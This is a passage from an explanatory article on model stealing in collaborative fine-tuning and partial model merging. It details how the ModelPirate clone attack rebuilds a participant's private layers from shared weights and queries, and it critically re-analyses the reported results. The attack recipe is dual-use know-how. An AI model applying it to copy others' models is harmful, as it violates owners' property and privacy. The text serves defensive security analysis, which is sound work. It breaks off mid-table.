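# Defending against model stealing in collaborative fine-tuning and model merging

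## What participants share, and what can be stolen

Model merging and collaborative fine-tuning let several organisations combine what their machine-learning models have learned without combining their data. For example, a group of hospitals might each fine-tune the same public image model on their own scans and then merge the resulting models into one. Each hospital has to share something, usually part of its own model, and whoever receives that part can try to reconstruct the rest. Security researchers call this *model stealing* or *model extraction*. Its difficulty depends largely on what the attacker already knows, and most defences withhold some of that information.

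### Layers, weights and fine-tuning

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the computation of layer $i$ as

$$f_i(a) = g_i\left(A^{(i)}a + B^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, the table $A^{(i)}$ holds the layer's weights, the list $B^{(i)}$ holds its biases, and $g_i$ is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and practitioners usually call both "weights". Anyone who has the weights and knows how the layers fit together can run the model. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per possible answer, and a final step rescales the scores into probabilities.

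Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly start from a base model, a pre-trained network that is usually public, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights but not the arrangement of its layers. The task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, so it contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

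Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. To use less, participants can freeze the base model and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. In the common low-rank form, the adapter stores the change to a weight table as the product $BA$ of two thin tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and an inner dimension of 8, this reduces the numbers to train from a million to 16,000. *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) treats this product as a task vector and adds it to the pre-trained weights to get the finished model. If the base model is public, the adapter is the only secret part of the fine-tuned model, so leaking it exposes the whole model.

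### Merging by adding up task vectors

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes merging as combining independently trained networks directly in weight space, with no further training data and little or no optimisation. An ensemble, the older alternative, runs every model on each input and pools the answers. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a merged model is a single model and needs no more resources to run than one of its ingredients. Medicine is an obvious use, since hospitals can rarely send patient records to each other. But merging does not automatically keep those records private. *MedForge* (2025), a proposal for building medical models from many institutions' contributions, warns that existing merging methods often rely on raw data.

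The basic recipe is task arithmetic, from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Write $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights and $\theta_t$ for those of the model fine-tuned on task $t$. Then

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau_t$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling number that whoever does the merging chooses. Take a single weight that is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in hospital A's model and 0.40 in hospital B's. The task vectors at that position are +0.20 and −0.10, and with $\lambda = 1$ the merged weight is 0.60. Setting $\lambda = 1/T$ gives the plain average of the fine-tuned models, here 0.55. The opposite signs in the example are what the literature calls interference: each hospital's change partly cancels the other's, and the merged model can end up worse at A's task than A's own model was.

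Adding weights position by position only makes sense if the positions correspond, so the models need the same architecture and, in practice, the same base model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* that models with a shared base stay close together in weight space, within one region of low error, so a point on the line between two of them is usually a working model too. The shared base also gives the attacker a head start, because every participant already has it and the victim's secret is only the difference between the base and the victim's model.

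A participant can also use the formula in reverse to recover another participant's model. Suppose A and B merge their whole models by plain task arithmetic and both receive the result. A knows $\theta_0$, $\lambda$ and its own task vector, so it can compute $\tau_B = (\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_0)/\lambda - \tau_A$ and add $\theta_0$ to get B's model exactly. Hiding B's upload from A therefore doesn't protect B's model. With ten participants, A recovers only the sum of the other nine task vectors, which is much less useful. Merging methods that discard or reweight parts of the task vectors also make the subtraction inexact.

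Parties can also train together instead of merging once at the end. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends updated weights to a server, which averages them and sends the average back. This cycle repeats, and each round discloses a new set of weights. Split training instead divides the model's layers between a client and a server, so neither holds the complete model.

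### Partial merging

An obvious response to all this is to send less. In partial merging, a participant cuts its model at some layer and sends only one side of the cut. Wu, Hao and Lim, in *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging*, the 2026 study of clone attacks on such models, define it for a model of $L$ layers with a split at layer $l$. Layers 1 to $l$ of participant $n$'s fine-tuned model are its shared part $S_n$, and layers $l+1$ to $L$ are its private part $P_n$. The merging server combines the shared parts:

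$$S_m = M(S_1, \dots, S_N)$$

with $M$ standing for whatever merging method it uses, task arithmetic for example. Every participant gets $S_m$ back and runs it with its own private part on top. Wu and colleagues write the resulting model as $S_m + P_n$, where the plus sign means "followed by" and not addition.

With twelve layers and $l = 9$, each hospital sends its first nine layers and keeps the last three. An incoming scan passes through the nine merged layers, which all the hospitals share, and then through the hospital's own three. Those three were trained on the output of the hospital's original first nine layers, so the model may lose some accuracy on the hospital's task now that they receive the merged layers' output instead. In return, the hospital never sends the layers that turn general image features into its diagnoses.

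Researchers first split models this way for reasons other than security. The "partial zip" in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (2023) merges most of the layers and leaves the later ones as separate heads when the models' outputs are incompatible or merging every layer would lose too much accuracy. *MedForge* gives efficiency and reduced computation as its reasons. Federated learning has its own versions, which differ in the layers they keep local. Among the schemes compared in *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024), FedPer keeps the last layers local and LG-FedAvg keeps the first. A layer kept local was therefore not necessarily chosen to be hard to reconstruct.

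### Three attackers

The most studied attacker in this setting is another participant. Wu and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" one, which follows the protocol and sends a genuine shared part, but tries to learn what it can from whatever it receives. It has the base model, its own fine-tuned model, its own data and the merged shared part $S_m$. Depending on how the parties arrange the merge, it may also see the victim's individual shared part $S_v$. If the victim offers its model as a service, the attacker can submit inputs and collect the answers. The attacker doesn't have $P_v$, so it tries to build a substitute.

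The merging server sees each participant's shared part separately, before blending. In full merging, it therefore gets everyone's complete model without an attack. In partial merging, it lacks the private parts, and unless it is also a customer of the victim, it may have no answers from the victim's model to learn from. Wu and colleagues recommend a trusted merging entity to keep the victim's shared part hidden from hostile participants, but this moves the risk to the server.

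Outsiders, who take no part in the merge, are of two kinds. Some can only send queries, for instance through a web service. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists their resources, which include a query budget (the number of inputs they can submit before rate limits or cost stop them), computing power, time, and whatever substitute data they can find. Others download weights that the owner has published, so they don't need to query the owner's model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that a developer cannot recall open weights after release.

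These roles can overlap. A company that runs the merging server may also contribute a model and pay for access to a rival's service, and it then has all three sets of information.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) uses three terms. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and may be able to submit queries. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights.

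Taken literally, that means someone who has downloaded a model but not its training data is a grey-box attacker. Li and colleagues call this access white-box, which is the more practical usage for merging because merging requires only the weights.

A participant in a partial merge is an unusual kind of grey-box attacker, because it may have white-box access to the first nine layers of a model but only black-box access to the last three. Wu and colleagues classify these attackers by whether they know the victim's own shared part, whether they know the structure of the private part (how many layers, of what type), and whether they hold a sample of the victim's training data. This gives eight kinds of attacker, and the security of a partial merge depends on which of them is realistic.

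### What counts as a stolen model

An attacker who can only send queries cannot recover the exact weights of most networks of the kind in use, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues explain that multiplying the weights and bias going into a neuron by a positive number, then dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the output either. In merging, participants voluntarily share their exact weights, so this limit matters only for the part they keep private.

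Jagielski and colleagues then distinguish three attainable goals, from hardest to easiest.

A *functionally equivalent* copy $\hat O$ of a model $O$ gives the same output for every possible input $x$: $\hat O(x) = O(x)$. In the worst case, extracting such a copy takes an impractical number of queries. The paper constructs small two-layer networks that return zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to happen to query the one tiny region where they don't. If such a network is only twelve neurons wide and reads images with 256 brightness levels, the attacker needs on the order of $256^4$ queries, about four billion.

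*Fidelity* is the share of inputs, drawn from some realistic source, on which the copy gives the same answer as the victim's model, right or wrong. *Task accuracy* is the share on which the copy's answer matches the true label. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) makes the same distinction.

Suppose the victim's model sorts ten scans into "healthy" and "ill" and gets scans 9 and 10 wrong. Three thieves each build a clone:

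| Model | Wrong on scans | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's model | 9, 10 | 80% | – |
| Clone A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Clone B | none | 100% | 80% |
| Clone C | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |

Clone A reproduces the victim's model's answers, including its mistakes. The two need not be functionally equivalent, since they could still give different answers on scans from another make of machine. Clone B diagnoses more accurately than Clone A but matches the victim's model less closely. Clone C is exactly as accurate as the victim's model but disagrees with it on four scans out of ten.

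The two measures constrain each other. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, fidelity is at least $a + b - 1$. When both are 98% accurate, fidelity is at least 96% and the distinction hardly matters. At 70% accuracy, fidelity can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, so the clone's accuracy alone doesn't show how closely it matches the original.

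Which measure matters depends on what the thief wants. A thief who wants a free diagnostic model cares about accuracy, while one preparing a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the victim's system, cares about fidelity, because inputs that fool a faithful clone are more likely to fool the original. Wu and colleagues train their clone to match the victim's outputs but judge it by clone accuracy, its accuracy on the victim's task. They count an attack as successful when clone accuracy exceeds merged accuracy, the accuracy of the victim's own partially merged model on that task. A clone just below that threshold could still be a serious loss to the victim. An attacker could also, in principle, achieve high clone accuracy without stealing much, if the base model and the attacker's own data account for most of it, so clone accuracy is best compared with the accuracy the attacker could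 have reached alone.

### Unauthorised merging and data extraction

An attacker who clones a model builds a substitute for something they don't have. In what Li and colleagues call "model merging stealing", the attacker already has the model, because its owner has fine-tuned and published it, often under a licence that forbids commercial use. The attacker merges it with models of their own to acquire its skill, which takes only a few additions per weight. The theft is difficult to prove afterwards because merging can destroy the watermarks that owners embed in their weights. The countermeasure is an unmergeable model, which works normally by itself but fails when merged. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) describes the same contest between owner and attacker, in which the attacker has both the protected model and the public base model.

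Extracting training data is a separate threat because it targets the records a model learned from. NIST classifies it under data privacy, and model extraction under model privacy. Merging can also expose training data. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues) describes a malicious merging party that extracts personal information from a language model through the merge, and *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues) describes a participant that contributes a "phishing" model for a similar purpose. Both attackers tamper with what goes into the merge, so neither is honest-but-curious. A defence that stops cloning may do nothing against these attacks, and a clone may diagnose as well as the original without containing any recoverable patient records.

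### What each defence takes away

Owners can limit what they send, who sees it, and what their running model returns. For the last, Zhao and colleagues list rate limits, user authentication, and truncating or perturbing the outputs. When a model runs on other people's devices, secure hardware can keep the weights in a sealed part of the processor that the device's owner can't read. *MirageNet* (2026), a design of this type, describes the effect as reducing a fully exposed model to a black box. Li and colleagues object that such hardware doesn't suit openly released models, whose users run them on ordinary machines. They also discuss emulators, compressed stand-ins that an owner gives out in place of the real layers. They argue that a crude emulator isn't much use, but a precise one risks revealing the original.

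Each of these measures leaves something an attacker can use, so the last column of the table is as important as the second.

| Defence | What the attacker no longer has | Attacker it mainly affects | What the attacker may still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping layers private | Fine-tuned weights of layers $l+1$ to $L$ | Other participants, merging server | The base model's version of those layers, the merged shared part, answers to queries |
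| Hiding the shared layers and training data | The victim's own layers 1 to $l$, samples of its data | Other participants | The merged shared part, the base model, their own data |
| Limiting queries | A large set of the victim's answers to train on | Anyone who relies on queries | A small set of answers, public data |
| Limiting output detail | The probabilities behind each answer | Anyone who relies on queries | The answers themselves |
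| Withholding layers during joint training | Exact weights of the withheld layers | The party training the other layers | An emulator, or the numbers that pass between the two halves |
| Releasing an unmergeable model | Weights that line up with the base model's | Outsiders who download | A complete working model, the base model |
| Secure hardware | Direct sight of the protected weights | Whoever holds the device | Answers to queries, the public architecture |

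## What a clone attack recovers from a partially merged model

In a partial merge, each participant keeps its last few layers and sends the rest. Wu and colleagues designed an attack called ModelPirate to test how well another participant could rebuild the missing layers. The attacker built a clone more accurate than the victim's own merged model in 16 of 24 tests when it had two or three pieces of inside knowledge, but never when it had one or none.

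### How ModelPirate works

The attacker needs a substitute for the victim's private part $P_v$. It takes the best copy of the victim's early layers that it can get, freezes them, and attaches new layers on top. It then sends images to the victim's model, records the outputs, and trains the new layers until the clone gives similar outputs for the same images. The clone is

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x;\, k_s, P_v^*)$$

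where $k_s$ is the frozen part and $P_v^*$ is the substitute. An attacker that has the victim's own shared part $S_v$ uses it as $k_s$. Otherwise it falls back on the merged shared part $S_m$.

Training minimises the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the clone's outputs and the victim's. For a set $k_d$ of query images and $K$ possible answers, this is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in k_d} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left|\tilde f_c(i) - f_{v,c}(i)\right|$$

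Suppose the victim's model gives three classes the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an image, and the clone gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so this image adds their average, about 0.13, to the error. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the attacker needs no labelled images, but it does need the victim's numerical outputs.

Freezing the early layers leaves the attacker much less to train. If nine of a model's twelve layers are frozen, the attacker only has to train a replacement for the other three. *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (2022) had already described a similar attack on split training, called "model completion". The attacker holds the trained early layers, freezes them, and trains the missing top layers from random starting weights on a few labelled examples per class. This attacker doesn't need to query the victim's model. ModelPirate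 uses the victim's outputs in place of the labels and, when it can, starts from something better than random weights.

The attacker has a better starting point when it knows the structure of the private part, because it can copy the corresponding layers of the base model and train from there. The victim also began with those layers and only fine-tuned them, so the copy may need little correction. When the attacker doesn't know the structure, it uses a design by Wu and colleagues with two networks side by side. The deep network has the capacity to imitate a complicated private part, and the shallow one is meant to generalise better from a small number of examples. A final layer combines their outputs.

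The attacker in these experiments queries the victim's local model from before the merge, $S_v + P_v$. After the merge, the victim is supposed to run $S_m + P_v$, which is usually less accurate. An owner that offered only the merged version would give the attacker a worse model to imitate, and the main results don't cover that case.

### Eight kinds of attacker

Wu and colleagues label each of their eight attackers with three digits, indicating whether the attacker knows the victim's shared part, knows the structure of its private part, and has a sample of its training data. An attacker labelled 110 knows the shared part and the structure but has none of the data.

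*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and classified attackers by their knowledge of the target's training data, outputs and architecture. ModelPirate's list differs from this usual one because the shared part of the model varies instead of the outputs, which are the same for all its attackers. An attacker on an ordinary web service would have no shared part, because it never holds any of the victim's weights.

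A zero in the label means that the attacker uses a substitute. An attacker that lacks the victim's shared part uses the merged one, and an attacker that lacks the victim's data queries with images from its own task. So the experiments compare the victim's own shared part and data with inferior substitutes, and how inferior these are depends on how different the two participants' tasks are.

An owner's decision about which of the eight attackers to expect is partly a matter of judgement. Designers of secure hardware assume a well-informed attacker. In *MirageNet*, for example, the attacker knows the public architecture and may also have obtained some of the training data through techniques such as membership inference (testing whether a particular record was among the training examples). Structure is particularly hard to keep secret in a merge, because the victim's last layers have the same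 shape as the base model's unless the victim has rebuilt them. An attacker who isn't sure can assume the shapes match and check whether the resulting clone reproduces the victim's outputs.

### The test on CLIP

The main experiments use CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. Its developers trained it to match images with text, so it can classify images from the class names alone, before any fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues use three versions of its image network. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have 12 layers each and differ in how finely they divide the image. ViT-L/14 is larger, with 24 layers.

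The experiments merged models fine-tuned on five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN). The first 75% of the layers were merged layer by layer with task arithmetic, which left three private layers in the smaller networks and six in the larger one. By default the attacker made about 100 queries, and each result is an average over five random seeds. The main comparison is between the EuroSAT and DTD participants, and the appendices add MNIST, SVHN and some language tasks.

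The column headings in the table give the victim's task, and the attacker's task is the other one. Bold marks successful clones, which the study defines as those with higher accuracy than the merged model.

| What the attacker knows | DTD, B/32 | DTD, B/16 | DTD, L/14 | EuroSAT, B/32 | EuroSAT, B/16 | EuroSAT, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Merged accuracy (%)* | 52.77 | 54.84 | 72.50 | 67.67 | 79.11 | 95.04 |
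| *Older attack: Knockoff* | 7.18 | 7.18 | 2.13 | 52.22 | 57.22 | 16.70 |
| *Older attack: JBDA* | 3.88 | 3.56 | 3.19 | 23.48 | 29.33 | 18.63 |
| *Baseline: Random* | 2.93 | 2.13 | 35.37 | 10.44 | 12.67 | 38.70 |
| Nothing (000) | 2.39 | 2.45 | 1.91 | 15.74 | 17.89 | 14.74 |
| Shared part (100) | 37.27 | 8.54 | 2.44 | 53.74 | 31.07 | 23.61 |
| Structure (010) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 65.37 | 48.52 | 54.70 | 93.81 |
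| Data (001) | 18.88 | 26.22 | 20.53 | 60.07 | 60.04 | 59.67 |
| Shared part and data (101) | **68.35** | **60.79** | 31.23 | **96.83** | **95.81** | 79.37 |
| Structure and data (011) | 49.89 | **56.81** | **82.82** | 65.52 | 68.22 | 73.37 |
| Shared part and structure (110) | **85.15** | **78.40** | **97.87** | **98.38** | **98.93** | 52.54 |
| All three (111) | **62.89** | **65.42** | **98.19** | **96.34** | **96.52** | 63.22 |

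Random guessing would score about 2% on DTD, which has 47 classes, and 10% on EuroSAT, which has ten. An attacker that knows nothing about the victim's model does barely better. An attacker that has the shared part and knows the structure gets 98% on EuroSAT with ViT-B/32, some 30 points above the victim's merged model. It does this with about a hundred queries and no satellite images, since its own task is DTD and it queries with pictures of textures.

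The older attacks do poorly, but they were at a disadvantage. Knockoff queries the victim's model with images that can be unrelated to its task, and JBDA starts from a small set of relevant images and generates variations on them. Both attack a model behind a web service, so neither uses a frozen copy of the victim's early layers. Oliynyk and colleagues found that researchers could fairly compare only a small fraction of published attacks, because the attackers' knowledge differed so much. Here the gap between Knockoff and the best-informed versions of ModelPirate mostly reflects how much more a participant in a merge learns than an outside customer does.

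None of the 24 tests succeeded in the four scenarios that give the attacker at most one of the three items (four scenarios across six columns). In the other four scenarios, which give it two or three items, 16 of 24 tests succeeded. These totals come from counting the table's cells.

The study's abstract is more alarming, with Wu and colleagues writing that attackers recover "significant portions" of the private model's performance even when only a small fraction of the training data, the parameters *or* the structure leaks. The "or" suggests that one leak is enough, but it never was under the study's own rule for success. "Significant portions" is a looser standard, and some single-item attackers meet it. On EuroSAT, those with only the victim's data reach about 60%, but on DTD most of them stay below 30%. The shared part is also more than a small fraction of the parameters, since it covers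 three quarters of the layers. The abstract's broader warning, that merging without adequate protection leaves models highly vulnerable, fits the lower half of the table much better than the upper half.

### How much of the victim's data is enough

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the share of the victim's data that the attacker holds, from almost none to all of it. Clone accuracy rose with the share, and at 10% it already exceeded merged accuracy in every case they plotted. Those cases include attackers that know the model and attackers that don't, where "the model" presumably means the private structure.

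A tenth of the data can't be sufficient by itself, because in the main table an attacker with the victim's data and nothing else fails in all six columns. The attackers in this experiment must have had some other advantage, most likely the victim's shared part. They may also have made more queries. A tenth of a 20,000-image training set is 2,000 images, and sending each one to the victim's model once would take twenty times the default number of queries.

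Ten percent of an owner's dataset can leak without anyone breaking in, because participants in the same field may hold overlapping records or have drawn on the same public collection. Two hospitals that share patients, for example, could each hold part of the other's training data without knowing it.

### Which knowledge matters most

Wu and colleagues conclude that protecting the shared part and the training data matters more than hiding the structure of the private part, at least under their default settings. This can be checked against their table, which has four pairs of scenarios for each item that differ only in whether the attacker knows that item. On DTD with ViT-B/32, adding the shared part to an attacker that knows only the structure raises clone accuracy from 2.7% to 85.2%. Averaging the gains over all four pairs gives a rough value for each item. The figures below are calculated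 this way from the study's results, in percentage points, with both tasks combined.

| Network | Gain from the shared part | Gain from the structure | Gain from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 42 | 20 | 22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 31 | 27 | 29 |
| ViT-L/14 | 5 | 49 | 20 |
| All three | 26 | 32 | 24 |

The conclusion holds for ViT-B/32, where the shared part contributes about twice as much as any other item. For ViT-B/16, the three items are nearly level. For ViT-L/14, the order reverses, which is enough to put structure first in the overall average. The size of the private part may explain the reversal. The attacker has to replace six layers in ViT-L/14 instead of three, and a substitute trained on a hundred queries is probably a poor replacement for that much of a large network.

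But in these experiments, an attacker that knows the structure also starts from the base model's weights, while one that doesn't has to use the two-network design. The gain therefore comes from both knowing the layers and having a good starting point, and the starting point may well account for most of it. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that earlier work overlooked pre-trained models as a form of attacker knowledge, although a suitable one can give the attacker a considerable advantage. Every participant in a merge has a suitable one, the base model.

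If structure is effectively public, averages over all eight scenarios are misleading, and the four in which the attacker knows the structure are the ones to look at. Counting successes again:

| What the owner hides, if the structure is public | Successful clones (of 6) | Average clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 80% |
| Its training data | 5 | 85% |
| Its shared part | 2 | 66% |
| Both | 0 | 45% |

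Hiding the data alone prevents none of the successful attacks here, while hiding the shared part alone prevents more than half. Hiding both prevents all of them, though two clones still come fairly close to the merged accuracy, one reaching 65% against 72.5% and the other 93.8% against 95.0%. For an owner who keeps the base model's layout, the evidence therefore supports Wu and colleagues on hiding the shared part, but supports them on hiding the data only when the shared part is hidden too.

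The remaining option is to hide the structure by putting different layers on top. The results in the table are somewhat encouraging, since an attacker with the shared part but neither the structure nor the data averages only 26%. However, the owner would have to give up the pre-trained weights of the layers it replaces and train the new ones on its own data. The defense would also depend on the attacker having none of that data, because an attacker with both the shared part and the data succeeded in four of the six columns without knowing the structure.

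### Results that are hard to explain

In several places in the table, an attacker does worse with more knowledge, even though it could ignore whatever doesn't help. On DTD with ViT-B/32, an attacker with the shared part and the structure gets 85%, but one that also has some of the victim's data gets 63%. Of the 24 pairs of results that differ only in the attacker's data, five are worse with more data.

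Part of the explanation may be that the victim's data replaces the attacker's own images instead of adding to them. The clone could also be quite accurate before any training, because it combines the victim's early layers with the base model's last layers, and models that share a base stay close together in weight space. Training it on a hundred images might then lower its accuracy, by an amount that could depend on the images. The accuracy of an untrained clone would settle the question, but the table doesn't include it. A high score would be bad news for owners, because an attacker that received the shared part would hardly need to query the victim's model.

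With ViT-L/14 on EuroSAT, no attacker beats the merged model. The closest, at 93.8%, knows only the model's structure. When the attacker also has the victim's shared part, the clone's accuracy falls to 52.5%. This drop looks more like unstable training than a sign that larger models resist cloning, because the same network produces clones with 98% accuracy on DTD. If three runs out of five reached 80% and the other two fell to chance, the average would be 52%. The table gives averages without any measure of spread, so this explanation remains a guess.

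A separate problem is that the 98% accuracy of two clones on DTD seems too high. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports 83.6% on DTD for a CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on eight tasks together, including DTD, and then blended with the original model. A model fine-tuned on DTD alone, like the victim's, could do better than that, but probably not by 14 points. The two teams may have split the dataset differently, or the victim may have fine-tuned its model on some of the test images. The attacker's own training is an unlikely cause in one of the two cases, since the attacker that scored 97.9% used only satellite images. Both clones contain the victim's shared part, and the ViT-L/14 clone built without it, from the structure and the data, scored 82.8%, close to the published figure. If the victim's layers were trained on test images, the table would overstate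 how much the shared part improves accuracy on DTD. EuroSAT shows no such discrepancy, since the same blended model scored 98.7% and no ViT-L/14 clone exceeds that.

### Is merged accuracy a fair test of theft?

All the success counts so far depend on defining success as beating the victim's merged model. This definition makes commercial sense, because the victim has clearly lost something if a rival's copy outperforms the model the victim actually runs after the merge. But researchers normally compare a clone with the model under attack, as *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) explains. In ModelPirate, that is the victim's local model from before the merge. Wu and colleagues treat the local model's accuracy as an upper reference and the merged model's accuracy as a lower one, and use the lower one to define success.

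The lower bar also moves for reasons unrelated to the attack. Merged accuracy is low when the merged tasks interfere with each other, and some merging methods suffer from this far more than others. *FusionBench* (2024), a benchmark of merging methods, tested several on the same ViT-B/32 network. In a merge of six tasks, accuracy on DTD ranged from 54.9% with task arithmetic to 77.0% with the best method. In a merge of four tasks, accuracy on EuroSAT ranged from 83.3% to 98.9%. These were full merges with other sets of tasks, so the numbers don't transfer exactly. Still, with 77.0% and 98.9% as the bars, only one of the six successful ViT-B/32 clones would count as a theft. A participant that adopted a better merging method would therefore appear more secure, even though it had only improved its own model and the clones were exactly as good as before.

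Under the same rule, the 93.8% clone on EuroSAT counts as a failure because the merged model reached 95.0%, but a gap of 1.2 points would reassure few owners.

A more informative baseline is the accuracy the attacker could have reached alone, using the untuned base model. *FusionBench* reports 43.9% on DTD and 45.6% on EuroSAT for the untuned ViT-B/32. The original CLIP paper reports 46.0% and 54.1% for ViT-B/16, and 55.3% and 59.9% for ViT-L/14. Most of the poorly informed attackers did worse than the untuned model. One attacker got 2.7% on DTD with ViT-B/32, while the untuned model scores 44% given only the names of the 47 textures.

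Researchers who study models on users' devices apply another standard. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) says that schemes protecting only some of a model's layers assume the exposed layers reveal little more than a black-box interface would, and it disputes that assumption. For a merged model, the test is whether ModelPirate beats attacks that use only queries. The table below counts the clones that meet each standard. The last row uses the best result among Knockoff, JBDA and Random in each column, and all counts are calculated from the published figures.

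| What the clone has to beat | Attacker knows at most one item (of 24) | Attacker knows two or three (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's merged model | 0 | 16 |
| The untuned base model | 7 | 22 |
| The best older attack | 10 | 23 |

The zero in the first row changes when the threshold does, so it would be wrong to say that a single leak is harmless. The gap between the two columns remains, so an owner can rely on it more than on any particular count.

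Even a comparison with the untuned base model overstates what the attack gains when the attacker holds some of the victim's data, because the attacker could fine-tune the base model on that data itself. *Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners* (2024) compares several ways of tuning CLIP on a few labelled images per class. Without a victim model, these methods reach 77–84% on DTD and 87–98% on EuroSAT, though they were tested on a subset of the classes, which makes the task easier. The ViT-B/32 attacker with all three kinds of knowledge got 63% and 96% on the full tasks. From these figures, it's not obvious that the attacker gained much from the victim's model that it couldn't have got from the victim's data. The clearest evidence of theft comes from the attackers that had the shared part and the structure but no data, and still reached 98% on EuroSAT with both of the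 smaller networks.

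## Keeping layers private: how many, and which ones

Partial merging rests on a short argument:

1. The attacker does not have the victim's private layers.
2. Without those layers, the attacker cannot reproduce the model's behaviour.
3. So the model is safe from cloning.

An attacker can reproduce the model's behaviour without the private layers, which never leave the owner's machines. Many different sets of weights do the same job, and the attacker needs only one of them. The clones that scored 98% on satellite images contained none of the victim's last three layers.

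Whether withholding layers works therefore depends on how hard they are to replace. An owner can try to make that harder by withholding more layers or choosing different ones. But every participant also has the base model, which can cancel much of the benefit of either choice.

### How many layers to keep

Wu and colleagues repeated their clone attack with the split at each layer from 1 to 11 of a twelve-layer network. Clone accuracy generally rose with the number of shared layers. When the victim's task was DTD (textures) and the attacker's was EuroSAT (satellite images), the clone became more accurate than the victim's merged model at layer 7, with five layers still private. With the tasks swapped, the clone was more accurate at nearly every split except layer 1, where the victim keeps eleven layers private.

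These must have been well-informed attackers, since the poorly informed ones in the main experiments never beat the merged model, even with nine layers shared. Against a well-informed attacker, a participant working on textures could have stayed under the study's threshold by sharing six layers instead of nine. One working on satellite images could have shared only one layer, which would leave very little of the model merged. The safe number of layers therefore depends on the task, even for two participants in the same merge. This is possibly because the satellite dataset, EuroSAT, has only ten classes while the texture dataset, DTD, has 47, and a clone probably needs fewer examples to learn fewer classes.

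The sweep has the same problem as the study's other success counts, because the threshold for success is not fixed. The threshold is the merged model's accuracy, which also changes with the split between shared and private layers, so a clone can pass it early either because the clone is good or because the merged model is bad. With two shared layers and ten private ones, a bad merged model may be the reason.

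Keeping layers private can also make the merged model less accurate. Wu and colleagues found that merging 75% of the layers of ViT-B/32 retained at least 85.89% of the accuracy of a full merge, while communication and computation fell to about 75%. If the full merge scored 80% on some task, the partial merge would score at least 68.7%. That loss is noticeable, but an owner who would otherwise have to hand over the whole model might accept it.

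They also report that the accuracy of partial merging generally increases with the number of merged layers. This is odd for a participant's own task, because a participant that merges nothing runs its own fine-tuned model, which is usually more accurate on that task than the merged model. The increase would make sense if the tests covered the other participants' tasks, or if the unmerged layers came from the base model rather than the participant's model.

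If sharing layers only lowers accuracy on a hospital's own scans, a hospital that cares only about those scans has no reason to share any. Participants face a trade-off between usefulness and secrecy only if they want something from the others, such as the ability to read another hospital's kind of scan.

### A formula for choosing the split

Wu and colleagues propose a formula for choosing where to cut:

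$$L^* = \arg\min_{L}\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((1+l\epsilon)\,\phi_l - \lambda\,\Delta p_l\Big)$$

They describe $L$ as the number of private layers, but the terms in the sum weigh the costs and benefits of sharing layers 1 to $L$. The formula makes more sense if $L$ is the number of shared layers, so that is how the example below uses it. The other symbols are:

- $\phi_l$ is an estimate of how much information layer $l$ carries, and so how much it leaks when shared.
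- $\epsilon$ makes later layers count for more, because leakage accumulates. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the tenth layer's leakage counts double.
- $\Delta p_l$ is the improvement in the merged model's performance from sharing layer $l$.
- $\lambda$ sets how much performance is worth relative to secrecy. A participant that cares more about performance chooses a larger $\lambda$.

A hypothetical model has three layers that a participant could share, with $\phi = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, $\Delta p = (0.1, 0.4, 0.3)$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$.

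| Layer | Weighted leakage | Gain | Leakage minus gain | Average up to this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
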